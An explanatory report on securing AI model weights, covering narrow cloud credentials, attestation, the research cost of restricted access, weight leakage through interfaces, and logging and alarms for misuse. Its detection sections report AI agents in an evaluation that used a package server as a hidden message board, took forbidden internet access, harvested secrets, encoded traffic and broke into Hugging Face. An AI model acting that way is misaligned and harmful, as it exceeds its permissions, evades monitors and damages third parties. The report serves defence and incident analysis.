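| aws:SourceVpce | Requires the request to come through the evaluation network's endpoint |
| aws:CurrentTime | Refuses to open files from 18:00 UTC |
| Action: s3:ListBucket | Lets the job see file names, so that it can find all the shards |
| Resource: …example-weights | Names the whole bucket, because AWS, like Google, treats listing as an action on the bucket |
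| s3:prefix | Limits the listing to run 17's folder |
| Action: kms:Decrypt | Lets the job use an encryption key |
| Resource: …key/KEY-ID | Names the one key it may use |
| kms:ViaService | Allows the key's use only when S3 is decrypting a file for the job |

The listing and decrypting permissions have no deadline of their own. After 18:00 the job could still see file names until its credentials expired, but it couldn't open the files.

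With a real key name, the policy has about 600 characters without spaces, under the 2,048 allowed. Each additional run would add about 50, so roughly 29 more runs would reach the limit. AWS also compresses the policy and sets a separate limit on the compressed size, so a request can fail even when the text is short enough.

The launcher sets how long the credentials last. AWS allows up to 12 hours, but its *Methods to assume a role* gives a one-hour limit for role chaining (using one role's credentials to assume another). A launcher running under an assumed role would therefore have to issue four sets of credentials to cover four hours. The date in the policy ends the read permission at 18:00 even if the last set hasn't expired.

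The job may not need four sets of credentials, because an evaluation usually reads the weights only while the model loads. One set lasting 15 minutes, the shortest lifetime AWS allows, could be enough. But a thief with a ten-gigabit connection could copy 1,125 gigabytes in that time, so limiting which files a credential can open protects the other runs more reliably than shortening its lifetime.

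The machine itself must not have a broader role, such as the full evaluation role, because the job's code could then get that role's credentials from the metadata service and ignore the narrow ones. The example suits machines where the developer controls how jobs get their credentials. On SageMaker, the platform assumes the role, and session tags can instead limit which folder the job can access.

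### Forty researchers and fifty runs

The organisation with 137 effective readers had 40 researchers who could launch jobs or edit notebooks. Suppose it has 50 training runs, and one shared role can read them all. Each combination of a researcher and a run that the researcher can read is a person-run pair:

40 researchers × 50 runs = 2,000 pairs

If the organisation instead opens each run only to the 4 people working on it, the number falls by 90%:

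50 runs × 4 people = 200 pairs

Each run now has 4 researchers who can read it, down from 40, and each researcher can read an average of 5 runs, down from 50. A stolen researcher account exposes about five runs, and stolen credentials for one job expose one. All 40 researchers can still read some weights, so simply counting effective readers would not show the improvement.

The figure of 200 depends on the launcher checking who is asking. If it starts a job on any run for any researcher, each job has narrow credentials but 2,000 pairs remain, because a researcher can ask for a different run. The organisation also has to restrict other routes, such as an experiment tracker that can read the whole bucket.

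With S3 Access Grants, the organisation could record these permissions as 200 grants to individuals or 50 grants to teams, far below the limit of 100,000. AWS's *Setting up trusted identity propagation with SageMaker Studio* explains how to connect the grants to SageMaker so that a training job reads storage with the permissions of the person who submitted it rather than those of a shared role.

### The system that issues the credentials

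The launcher must be able to issue a credential for any of the 50 runs, so the role behind those credentials must be able to read all 50. An intruder who controls the launcher can request a credential for any run, or omit the session policy and get one that can read all of them.

Ready-made services have the same weakness. AWS recommends that S3 Access Grants customers start by registering a default location, which covers all their buckets in a region and uses one role. Google Cloud's example starts with a service account that can read every bucket the company owns. Google also describes a token broker, a server on a private network that gives narrowed tokens to many programs. Anyone who controls that server could request broader tokens.

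Suppose six engineers run the launcher and none of them is among the 40 researchers. Each can reach all 50 runs:

6 engineers × 50 runs = 300 pairs

That brings the total to 500. The six engineers account for more of it than the 40 researchers do.

The organisation could split the launcher into ten, each with a role that can read five runs. An intruder in one launcher would then get five runs instead of 50. S3 Access Grants allows a similar split, because customers can register up to 1,000 locations and give each its own role. But if the same six engineers maintain all ten launchers, there are still 300 pairs of engineer and run. To reduce that number, the organisation would have to divide the work among different people or require a second person to approve changes.

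Narrow credentials are still worthwhile. Evaluation and training jobs run on many machines and load a lot of outside code, so their credentials are probably much easier to steal than the launcher's. If the jobs' credentials are narrow, the organisation can concentrate its strictest protections on the launcher, which is one small program.

### Separating the file from its key

A developer can protect the weights even from the launcher by giving a different team control of the permission to decrypt them. How much this helps depends on where decryption happens.

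With server-side encryption, S3 decrypts the file before sending it, so an intruder in the launcher gets readable weights if the evaluation role has permission to both read and decrypt the file.

A developer can at least limit the decrypt right to one run with a policy that checks the file name S3 sends to the key service. This check fails with Bucket Keys, a money-saving option described in AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys*. When the option is on, S3 sends the bucket's name instead of the file's, so the key service can no longer distinguish run 17 from run 18.

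A stronger design encrypts the checkpoint before the upload and releases the key only to a machine that proves which software it is running. This proof is called attestation. AWS (2025) made it generally available for the machines it rents through EC2, including those with GPUs, in September 2025. A developer could use it as follows:

1. The developer builds a machine image, which is the complete software that a machine starts from. The build produces measurements, short codes that change if the software changes.
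2. The key team writes the approved measurements into the key's policy.
3. The training job encrypts each checkpoint with a data key and uploads it, along with a copy of the data key that only the key service can decrypt.
4. An evaluation machine starts from the approved image. A security module built into the platform measures the software as it starts.
5. The machine downloads the encrypted checkpoint and sends the key service a signed document containing its measurements and a public key.
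6. If the measurements match the policy, the key service encrypts the data key with that public key and sends it back. Only the evaluation machine has the private key that can open it.
7. The machine decrypts the checkpoint in its own memory.

A sample key policy from AWS allows decryption only if the request comes from a named role and the measurements match. In the evaluation example, the session policy would also have to drop its last condition, because the job now contacts the key service directly instead of through S3.

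A thief who copies the evaluation role's credentials to another machine, or a researcher who starts a job under that role with different software, can then download run 17 only in encrypted form. The six launcher engineers could still issue read credentials for all 50 runs, but they would need an approved machine to decrypt anything. This works only if people other than those engineers control the key's policy and approve the images.

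The key's default policy can undo these restrictions. According to AWS, a new key created without a policy gets one that gives the account full access and lets its administrators grant decrypt permission through ordinary role policies. Adding a rule for approved machines doesn't remove that access. Unless the key team also narrows the default rule, an administrator could let a notebook role decrypt without attestation.

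The measurements also change whenever the developer updates the image, so someone has to approve each new version before machines that use it can decrypt the weights. That is manageable for a serving system that changes once a week, but it would work badly for a notebook, where researchers keep installing packages and running new code. The measurements cover the image a machine starts from, so they wouldn't reflect what a researcher installed afterwards.

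### What can still leak from memory?

A machine has to hold the weights in usable form while it runs the model. Attestation shows that the machine started with approved software, but approved software can have flaws. An intruder who takes over the running model server may be able to copy the weights from its memory without making a request to S3 or the key service. Benchmark code on the same machine might do the same.

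Isolation inside the machine can reduce this danger. AWS describes a medical language model that runs in an enclave, a sealed-off part of a machine with its own memory. The enclave obtains the key through attestation and decrypts the model inside, so the rest of the machine has no access to the weights. Users send questions and get answers over a narrow channel. An intruder elsewhere on the machine can't simply read the model file, though a flaw in the model server inside the enclave could still expose the model.

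The weights can also leave memory if a program saves a decrypted copy to disk to speed up its next start, or writes its memory to a file when it crashes. In reinforcement learning, machines that get the weights directly from the trainer don't contact the key service, so they don't have to prove what they are running. The developer would have to apply the same protection to those transfers. The model's answers also leave the machine, and someone who collects enough of them can train an imitation without the weights.

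In the evaluation example, the job can't open another file after 18:00, but the model it has already loaded can keep running until somebody stops the job.

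## Which research tasks suffer when access is narrowed?

The evaluation job in the last example was easy to restrict because somebody knew in advance which run it needed and roughly how long it would take. Much research is less predictable, so narrow access can stop a job from opening a file it needs or make a researcher wait for permission, and the harm depends on the task.

### Restarting a failed run at night

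A training run that crashes at 2 a.m. can still restart if its access is limited to its own folder, but it stalls if its credential has expired or a person must approve every read.

The cost of waiting for a person depends on how often runs fail. At Lablup's rate of one failure every 56 hours, a run would fail about 24 times in 55 days. Suppose nobody could approve a restart during eight hours of each night. About 8 of the failures would fall in those hours and wait four hours on average:

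8 × 4 = 32 hours, or 2.4% of the 1,320 hours

A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 50 failures a day would typically crash within half an hour of the last approver going to bed and sit idle until morning. It would lose nearly a third of its time, which is expensive but bearable.

The launcher can fix this by automatically issuing a new credential at each restart, without needing approval, and limiting it to that run. If the run branches off another run's checkpoint, the credential can cover the parent run too.

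### Comparing checkpoints across runs

Suppose a researcher notices odd behaviour in run 17 and wants to know whether four other runs have it too. In the example with 50 runs, each researcher could read about five, so the other four may all be closed. If each run's team has an 80% chance of answering a request on the same day, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The researcher may also decide not to ask, because a hunch that would take ten minutes to check may not seem worth four emails. Nobody would record that the check was skipped.

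Often the researcher needs only the models' answers. The developer can load each checkpoint on a model server and let the researcher send prompts to its endpoint, as the marking software in an evaluation system does. The researcher could then question all 50 models without being able to download any of them. However, a model with 70 billion parameters needs at least two 80-gigabyte GPUs at two bytes per parameter, so keeping 50 models of that size loaded would take at least 100 GPUs. Loading them on request would take fewer GPUs but be slower.

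An endpoint does not help researchers who need to compare weights directly, for example to measure how far two runs have drifted apart. A job could read both checkpoints and return only the measurement. Security staff would have to review the job's code, but researchers could then use it on any pair of runs.

### Merging and distilling models

Merging makes a new model by combining the weights of existing ones. In the simplest case it takes a weighted average of models A and B:

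M = αA + (1 − α)B

The merging job has to read both files, so no endpoint can replace them. The researcher who orders the merge doesn't have to read them, but this protects the weights only if the output is protected too. With α = 1, the "merged" model is a copy of A. With any other value except zero, someone who can read M and B can work out A, apart from rounding:

A = (M − (1 − α)B) / α

The job should therefore write its output to a folder the researcher can't read, and the researcher can test the result through an endpoint. Researchers usually try many values of α, so approving a set of models once makes more sense than approving each merge.

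Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's answers, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. An endpoint can supply both, so the job that trains the student doesn't need to read the teacher's checkpoint. Some methods also train the student to match the teacher's internal activity, which an ordinary endpoint doesn't return.

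### Studying a model's internal activity

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a model produces its answers. They record the numbers that pass between its layers, called activations, and often change some of them to see what happens. They usually do this by loading the weights on a machine they control. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights.

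Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe a way to run such experiments remotely. NNsight is a programming library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps large open-weight models loaded on shared machines. An experiment goes like this:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code, for instance to set three neurons in one layer to a high value and see which word comes next.
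2. NNsight turns the code into a graph, which lists the operations and the places in the model where they attach.
3. The researcher's computer sends the graph to NDIF.
4. NDIF runs the model with those operations inserted and returns the values that the researcher asked to save.

In the paper's example, switching on the three neurons makes the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Researchers can also compute gradients (which show how a small change in one number would affect the output), alter weights and run training loops. They work on a copy of the parameters, so one user's changes don't affect anyone else's experiment.

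Remote access can save time. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters on a standard experiment that swaps activations between prompts. Sending the request over the network added roughly the same delay for every model size, and for models of 3 billion parameters or more, the experiment ran faster remotely than on the researcher's own allocated machine. Researchers using NDIF also don't have to load the model, which takes longer for larger models.

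Many researchers would struggle to use the largest models even if they had the files. The same paper surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied weak models, although much better open ones were available. It suggests that engineering difficulties are part of the reason. For example, a model with 530 billion parameters takes up a terabyte of GPU memory.

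Remote tools still leave some work undone:

- NDIF offers only the models that its operators have loaded. Someone who wants to follow one feature through 200 checkpoints of a training run would need somebody to load all 200.
- It doesn't offer closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude. The paper argues that companies could run the same design themselves without giving up the secrecy of their weights.
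- Research on the serving software itself, such as a new way of splitting a model over many GPUs, needs control of the machines.

Anthropic's internal tool Garçon lets users run arbitrary code inside the model's program, according to Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. That makes it unsafe for several people to share one running model, so each user needs a separate one, which is expensive. This code can presumably read the weights too, unless something else limits what leaves the machine.

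### How much can leak through an interface?

NDIF serves models whose weights are already public, so a leak would do little harm. A developer that used the same design for a secret model would have to be more careful. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply an input x by a table of weights W:

y = Wx

A researcher who can choose the input x and save the output y can set one number in x to 1 and the rest to 0, which makes y equal to one column of W. By repeating this for every position in x, the researcher can recover all of W without opening a file.

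RAND gives similar warnings. Even a function that returns a single weight can expose all of them if someone calls it repeatedly. A training tool that lets users define the loss (the score that training tries to reduce) can also leak the weights, because an engineer can define a loss that reveals them.

RAND therefore recommends that even authorised staff use the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard, and suggests these options:

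| Interface | What the researcher can do | What makes copying hard |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Get answers, or fine-tune the model through two fixed operations | Security staff have checked that the functions are difficult to abuse |
| Capped output | Run any code | Only a small amount of data can leave the server |
| Isolated network | Run any code and see all its output | The computer has no outside connections, and nobody can carry storage devices in or out |

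The cap is probably the most useful for interpretability, because researchers can still write whatever code they like. RAND's example is a quota of 1 gigabyte per person per month, for at most 50 accounts. It advises developers to assume that a thief would keep only 4 bits of each weight, which makes a trillion-parameter model 500 gigabytes. One researcher would need about 42 years to copy it, and an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need 10 months. RAND also suggests capping total output at 1% of the weights per year, or 5 gigabytes for this model. The 50 quotas add up to 600 gigabytes a year, so a developer can't adopt both figures for a model of this size.

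Under a one-gigabyte cap, researchers could download raw activations for only about 61,000 tokens, or roughly a hundred pages of text, from a layer that is 8,192 numbers wide at two bytes per number. They would have to do most of their analysis on the server and download only the results, which NDIF already allows. Some of RAND's experts considered such caps extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought they would fail to stop theft and would severely harm legitimate work.

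Ordinary endpoints leak weights more slowly. RAND estimates that extracting all of them through a model's answers at 100 tokens per second would likely take months. But a thief may settle for distillation, which trains an imitation on the model's outputs. Probabilities give the imitator more to learn from than text alone, so a developer might reserve them for its own staff.

### Debugging a serving fault

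When a deployed model starts giving garbled answers, an engineer has to find out whether the checkpoint file is damaged, its conversion went wrong, or the serving software has a bug. A natural first step is to load the checkpoint in a different program and compare the results. If only the serving machines can read the file, the engineer has to request access first, which delays the fix for customers.

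Some checks don't require the engineer to read the weights. A program on the serving machine can detect damage by comparing the file's checksum with the one recorded at release. The engineer can send the failing prompt to a second server that runs the previous version. A reviewed tool could also report the average activation in each layer on both servers and show where the averages begin to differ.

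For the remaining cases, companies often keep emergency ("break-glass") access. RAND's experts worried about it because it bypasses many other defences. They said the people who hold it may work in legal or compliance roles and may be easier to attack than engineers. At its highest security level, RAND puts security ahead of keeping the service running, so staff couldn't connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

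Most developers would probably find that too strict. They could instead create an emergency role that gives access only to the released model, expires after an hour and requires two on-call employees to activate it together. If both answer their phones, the delay is a few minutes.

### Deriving permissions from use

All of these arrangements require somebody to know what each identity needs. Another approach is to watch what it uses and remove everything else. Netflix did this with a program called Repokid, which one of its developers, Travis McPeak, explained to Farrow (2018), in *Interview with Travis McPeak*:

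1. Each new application gets its own role with a standard set of low-risk permissions.
2. Netflix records which permissions the application uses.
3. After a set time, Repokid removes the unused ones.
4. If developers need one back, they ask the security team, which restores it after a quick conversation.
5. If a removal breaks something, the team can return to the earlier permissions at the push of a button.

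The security team could be generous in step 4 because Repokid would remove any restored permission that stayed unused. When people stopped using an application altogether, its role eventually lost all its permissions, so abandoned service accounts did not keep their access.

McPeak acknowledged that the method fails for applications that need a permission only rarely. Netflix excluded these applications, which he said were relatively few, and reviewed them by hand. According to Security Boulevard's *Least privilege automated and gift wrapped for you* (2021), Netflix later let staff use a self-service tool called ConsoleMe to get some permissions back without asking the security team.

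Cloud providers and security companies now offer similar tools. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer* describes one that finds unused roles, keys and permissions. Palo Alto Networks' *Achieve the principle of least privilege access* describes one that recommends removals for AWS roles, Azure service principals and Google service accounts.

These tools are less helpful for checkpoints than they sound. Repokid removes access to whole services that a role hasn't used, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Repokid*. A notebook role that has read one checkpoint from S3 would therefore keep access to every S3 file its policy covers. McPeak said in 2018 that Netflix next wanted to limit which S3 files a role could reach.

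AWS also has a tool that writes a new policy from up to 90 days of an identity's logs. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool doesn't identify individual actions on stored data, such as reading a file from S3, and it leaves out role passing. It also puts placeholders where bucket and folder names should go, so an administrator still has to decide which runs the role may read. A developer that wants to know which checkpoints a role has opened has to analyse the storage logs itself.

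### Why research suits this method poorly

An access policy based on past use works if future use is similar. Sanders and Yue (2019), in *Mining Least Privilege Attribute Based Access Control Policies*, tested this on 16 months of AWS logs from a software company. They excluded software identities, whose actions were so consistent that a tight policy could be derived directly from the logs. People were much harder to predict. The average active user performed 66 different kinds of action in the first month, but 168 over the whole period. A policy based on the first month would probably have blocked most of the kinds of action a typical user later performed.

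A notebook's execution role is a software identity, but a person decides what it does, so its logs are likely to resemble a researcher's more than a web server's. Access should be much easier to narrow for a serving system or a backup program, since it reads the same kinds of files every day.

Research also needs files that don't exist yet. If a researcher reads runs 12 and 17 in November, a policy that lists those two runs will block run 31 in December. Rare jobs cause trouble too. Suppose a quantization job runs at random times, on average once every 120 days. The chance that a 90-day record misses it completely is

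e^(−90/120) ≈ 47%

Sanders and Yue's results suggest a partial solution. They compared rules based on attributes of the user, action or resource with lists of the actions each person had used. The rules built from 30 days of logs correctly allowed more actions than the lists built from 120 days. For checkpoints, such a rule might let members of a project read all that project's runs, including future ones. This grants more access than anyone has used so far, but much less than access to the whole bucket. It still wouldn't cover a researcher who moves to a new project or wants to compare runs from several projects.

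### What does narrow access cost?

People who want to narrow access can point to how little of it gets used. Orca Security cites a 2023 Microsoft report finding that software identities used less than 5% of their permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) examined the code of 789 public applications built from short cloud programs. The applications had 418.75 permissions on average and needed 1.55. The study's excess-permission ratio was about 96 when all of an application's programs shared one policy, and 3.6 when each had its own.

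These figures count kinds of action, and stealing weights takes only one kind, reading. A role with full rights over S3 holds 106 permissions. If the role only ever reads files, a developer could remove the other 105 without slowing anyone down, and the role could still read every checkpoint. A role that can only read, but in every bucket, would score as fully used after opening one file. So the studies show that developers can safely remove many permissions, but not how many checkpoints they can close to researchers. Yeboah-Duako and Datta's applications were also ordinary cloud software from public repositories, not AI research systems.

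Some of the experts RAND interviewed took the opposite view, that security slows research too much, and the measures they expected to harm productivity, collaboration and culture were among the most controversial. RAND's benchmark for resisting insiders and organised criminals would let up to 100 people run code with capped output, 50 use an isolated network with direct access and 20 copy the weights. The 40 researchers in the earlier example would fit within the first two limits, but a laboratory with 500 would exceed all three. RAND also wants a security review before any sensitive action, and concedes that this may cause significant delay.

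RAND reports its experts' judgements but gives no figures for hours lost or experiments dropped. McPeak didn't say how often Repokid broke an application. Sanders and Yue measured how many actions a policy would wrongly block, but not how long people would wait for a correction. In an earlier paper, *Minimizing Privilege Assignment Errors in Cloud Services* (2018), they said such policies are always imperfect and described a choice between the risk of excess access and the effort of restoring missing access.

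That effort depends heavily on how fast a developer restores access. Suppose the 40 researchers each need two closed runs a month, or 80 requests altogether. If a self-service tool checks each request and opens the run in 10 minutes, the group loses about 13 hours a month. If each request takes a full working day, the group could lose up to 80 of its 800 working days, or 10% of its time. The true loss would be smaller, because people do other things while they wait. A developer could estimate the loss from its records of how many requests it gets, how long they take and how many it refuses.

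## Can misuse of a legitimate read right be detected?

Some jobs must be able to read each checkpoint, however narrowly a developer sets permissions. An intruder who takes over one of those jobs or copies its credentials can send the same requests for the same files, and the storage system will accept them because the identity has the right to read. Elastic says of the July intrusion at Hugging Face that an attacker's commands on a hijacked worker may look like the activity of a legitimate service account.

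A defender therefore has to look for permitted requests made in unusual circumstances, such as a read from the wrong machine, at the wrong time or in the wrong quantity. This requires a record of every read, which the three large clouds don't keep by default.

### Which reads do the clouds record?

AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all automatically log changes to an account, such as a new job or a new permission. They treat reading a file as use of data and record it in a separate log that somebody has to turn on.

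| Cloud | Log that shows individual reads | On by default? | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | CloudTrail data events | No | Role, session name, network address, file, bytes sent |
| AWS | S3 server access logs | No | Much the same, but entries can arrive hours late and some may be missing |
| Google Cloud | Data Access audit logs | No, for Cloud Storage | Service account, network address, file |
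| Azure | Storage resource logs | No | Network address and file, plus the reader's identity if the reader signed in through Entra |

On AWS, the session name is often the best way to tell jobs apart. The launcher chooses this name when it assumes a role, so it can include the job's number. If fifty jobs share a role and a session name, an investigator has little except the network address to tell them apart.

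A developer that encrypts its weights with a key in AWS's key management service gets a partial record of reads anyway, because AWS logs the use of these keys by default and S3 passes the file's name to the key service. If Bucket Keys are switched on, the log has far fewer entries, and they identify only the bucket.

#### What does the logging cost?

AWS's list price for data events has long been $0.10 per 100,000 entries. A large file produces many entries, because download software usually fetches it in pieces and each piece is a separate request. At 8 megabytes a piece, one read of a full 15-terabyte checkpoint (MLCommons' figure for a model with a trillion parameters) would produce

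15,000,000 MB ÷ 8 MB = 1,875,000 entries, or about $1.88

Logging a job that ran on 100,000 GPUs and restarted 50 times a day would cost about $94 a day, which is trivial next to the price of the GPUs. Storing and searching the log entries costs extra.

Training data is more expensive to log because it can be billions of small files. Logging ten billion reads would cost $10,000. AWS lets customers choose which buckets to log, so a developer can log the weight bucket and leave out the training data. The log would then miss reads of any checkpoint that somebody has copied into an unlogged bucket.

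#### Is the log fast enough?

CloudTrail typically delivers a log entry about five minutes after the request. The weights of Solar Open, the 102-billion-parameter model trained on Lablup's cluster, take up 204 gigabytes at two bytes each. Over a ten-gigabit connection, a thief could copy them in under three minutes, before the first entry arrived.

An alarm on the read itself may therefore only show the developer which checkpoints it has already lost. Alarms on earlier steps, when the intruder is still collecting identities, leave more time to respond.

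### Useful signals and their false alarms

**One sign of misuse is a credential used from a new network.** Elastic has rules that raise an alert when one AWS token is used from several addresses, or when a machine's role is used from a network operator it hasn't used before. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* recommends this kind of rule because it is easy to set up and produces few false alarms. In that breach, the agents used an internal machine's credentials from outside. The rule will still raise some false alarms, for instance when a developer starts renting a new datacentre. It also misses an intruder who stays on the hijacked machine.

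**Unusual identity calls.** Someone who has just found a credential often checks which identity it belongs to. AWS has a request for this, and Elastic's rule raises an alert the first time an identity makes it. A training job may never need to make this request, but some ordinary software makes it at start-up, so an upgrade could trigger alerts on every machine at once. On Kubernetes, similar signals include requests for service-account tokens and a burst of reads from stored secrets.

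A job that reads checkpoints from an unrelated run may be misusing its access. For example, if a job that evaluates run 17 opens a file from run 31, someone should investigate. The read could still be legitimate, because some of the research tasks described earlier involve more than one run, such as comparing runs, merging models or starting from another run's checkpoint. Defenders can use this signal only if they have a list of which job belongs to which run.

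**Refused requests.** When an intruder tries to use a job for something its permissions don't allow, the request fails with an error that can be logged. If the job had broad permissions, the same request would succeed and there would be no error to log. Someone still has to look at the errors. According to Kaspersky, Hugging Face's systems blocked many of the agents' early attempts over several days, but nobody reacted.

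#### Volume

A stolen checkpoint can be small compared with what a job normally reads. Suppose an evaluation system tests every save of Solar Open. Lablup's cluster saved every 2 hours 14 minutes, or about 10.75 times a day, and the evaluation needs only the weights:

10.75 × 204 GB ≈ 2,190 GB a day

A thief who uses the evaluation role to copy one set of weights adds 204 gigabytes, or 9%, to the usual daily read volume. An alarm set at twice the usual volume would not go off. An alarm set at 5% above the usual volume would, but it would also go off whenever somebody repeated an evaluation, which adds the same amount. If the thief spread the copying over a week, the daily increase would be about 1.3%.

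For the training job, timing is a better signal of misuse than volume. The job reads 1.3 terabytes when it restarts and then normally nothing until the next restart, so even a small read in the middle of a run stands out.

The developer can also measure what leaves its network. Flow logs record how much data passes between two addresses, regardless of which identity sent it or whether it was encrypted. noze reports that Hugging Face used them to rule out bulk copying from one internal database. OpenAI is adding alarms for unusual volumes of data on approved outside connections. But a developer that sends checkpoints to rented clusters has large outgoing transfers every day, and a thief's copy could go to the same cloud provider.

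#### Decoys

A developer can put a fake checkpoint in the weight bucket, under a name like "run-51-final", and raise an alarm if anyone opens it. No job needs the file, so there are few innocent explanations, mainly backup software but also a curious researcher. The file should be as large as a real one, since anyone who can list the bucket can see its size. Storing 204 gigabytes of random numbers costs about $5 a month at typical prices.

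The decoy does nothing against a thief who already knows which run to take. Fake credentials may work better against intruders like those in July, who gathered keys in bulk and tested many of them. OpenAI now plans to use "deception-based tripwires", though it doesn't describe them.

### Why false alarms matter so much

If a developer runs 2,000 jobs a day that read checkpoints, and a rule wrongly flags one job in 200, staff would get 10 false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. There might be only one real theft in several years, so staff would soon stop looking closely at the alarms.

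If the developer sounds the alarm only when two rules flag the same job, and the two rules err independently, the rate falls to

1/200 × 1/200 = 1/40,000

At 2,000 jobs a day, that is about 18 false alarms a year. The actual number would be higher because the errors are partly linked. A new cluster, for example, would bring both a new network and an unusual volume of reads. The stricter rule would also miss thefts that set off only one signal.

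Testers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two infrastructure organisations at the same time with the same methods. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one organisation took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones and nobody responded. The testers read the security team's email to see whether anyone had noticed them.

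### What did defenders notice in 2023 and 2026?

#### Microsoft

Azure's logs can show a SAS token only when someone uses it, and only if logging is on. Even a complete log for Microsoft's leaked link would have been hard to interpret, because the public was meant to download models through it and an unfamiliar IP address would not have been suspicious. The one useful sign would have been a request for a file outside the models' folder. No published account mentions an alarm based on anyone's use of the link.

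#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and says links between several alerts exposed the intrusion. But the agents had a worker's credentials by 05:04 UTC on Saturday 11 July, and their last recorded action was about 57 hours later, at 14:14 on Monday.

Accounts of the delay differ slightly. According to noze's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, several tools raised alerts, but nobody gave them a high enough priority, so they weren't connected during the attack. Kaspersky says the software did connect them but failed to get the staff's attention. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week, which fits Kaspersky's version a little better.

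The logs were also hard to read afterwards because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search found only 25% of the secrets they had taken. Investigators found the rest after decoding the traffic. Hugging Face used AI agents to review more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It had to run an open-weight model on its own machines because commercial models refused to process material that looked like an attack.

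#### OpenAI

OpenAI staff saw warning signs well before the attack on Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using the package server as a message board, along with some forbidden internet access. OpenAI also describes alerts from its monitoring tools on three later dates:

- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation wasn't necessary.
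- On 5 July, after the package server had failed, another alert led responders to evidence that someone had administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt the server and blocked the known route, and cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July.
- On 19 July, a tool flagged unusual identity-related calls by roles connected with the package server. This alert opened the investigation that led to Hugging Face.

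The first alert had an innocent explanation, since a cybersecurity test is likely to involve scanning. The second is harder to excuse, and Jake Williams, an outside expert for the advisory firm IANS, says in its *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that failing to add monitoring at that point was "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

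The third alert supports the case for watching identity calls, but it came late. Responders began stopping the evaluation almost three hours after the agents read the 956 secrets. In that time, a thief with the right credential could have copied Solar Open's weights about 60 times.

The alert also did not reveal the connection with Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered it a day later, after finding Hugging Face credentials in an outside account the agents had used. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

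OpenAI now also monitors its agents' written reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI made that judgement in hindsight, and the method works only when the intruder is the developer's own model.

Neither company describes an alarm triggered by reading a checkpoint. The July record supports monitoring identities, but it includes no test of whether storage logs would reveal the theft of weights.

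### One identity for each job

In the volume example, the theft was hard to detect because one role did all the evaluations. If each evaluation has its own identity, the expected total for that identity is 204 gigabytes, and a second copy doubles it. The other signals also become clearer, because an identity that belongs to one job should appear only on that job's machines, open only that run's files, and show no activity after the job ends.

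A shared role has no such pattern. If it reads all 50 runs in an ordinary week, reading any one of them is not unusual.

The shared credential for OpenAI's package server caused the same problem, because a log entry showing its use did not identify the job. Responders also couldn't withdraw the credential from one suspicious job without affecting all the others. With separate identities, they could shut down one job on weak evidence, since only that job's work would be lost if they were wrong. A developer could then act on alarms that it would otherwise have to ignore.

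Separate identities also make it easier to combine small signals. *17,000 個動作，為什麼沒叫醒值班工程師？* (knightmare, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, recommends putting one task number on every related log entry, from the model's tool calls to the creation and use of each token. An unfamiliar destination in one log and a rare token in another then show up as parts of the same task. IANS similarly advises companies to compare agents' activity across separate runs.

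None of this catches a researcher who starts a legitimate job on a training run they are allowed to read and keeps a copy of the checkpoint. The developer would have to notice the copy leaving its systems. An intruder who controls the launcher can also create identities that look normal, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to switch off the logging. Keeping the logs in a separate account makes them harder to delete.

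### A register of every copy

All these methods depend on knowing where the checkpoints are. Logging covers only the buckets someone has chosen to log, so reading a forgotten copy elsewhere may leave no trace. If a developer logs reads of 480 of its 500 checkpoint copies, a thief who finds one of the other 20 can take that one instead.

A register is a list of all the copies. For each one, it could record:

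- the model, the run and the training step
- the location, including any outside provider
- the format, such as a full save, merged weights or a 4-bit version
- the encryption key
- the jobs that should be reading it
- the date on which someone should delete it

A program can use this list to check whether each read came from a job that was supposed to make it. After an alarm, the developer can also use the list to see which models the stolen identity could have opened.

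People can't maintain such a list by hand. A developer with 50 runs saving as often as Lablup's cluster did would add about 475 checkpoints a day. The software that writes, converts or copies a checkpoint has to make the entry. A second program should search storage for large files that aren't on the list, because a researcher who copies a checkpoint by hand will probably forget to add it.

The search has to cover the disks of machines that have run a model and notebooks' local storage, as well as buckets. It can't easily cover copies at an outside provider, so the developer has to rely on what the provider reports about those. Even a determined search can miss something, as OpenAI's did at first in July.

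## What do security standards, laws and developers' own policies require?

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for advanced AI models promise to keep a register of every place where they store the models' weights. California requires large developers to describe how they protect weights but lets them choose the methods. The most detailed recommendations are RAND's, and they are voluntary.

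Security standards, laws and developers' own policies all cover employees more fully than service identities. RAND and the EU code each have rules for software that can read weights, but some of those rules only make sense for a person.

### Five security levels

Each of RAND's five security levels (SL1 to SL5) describes a system that can probably keep out a certain class of attacker. A developer at one level also has to meet the levels below it.

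| Level | Attackers it should stop | Stored copies of the weights | Access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in ordinary cloud datacentres, with basic encryption | Relevant groups of employees; a log records which account read them |
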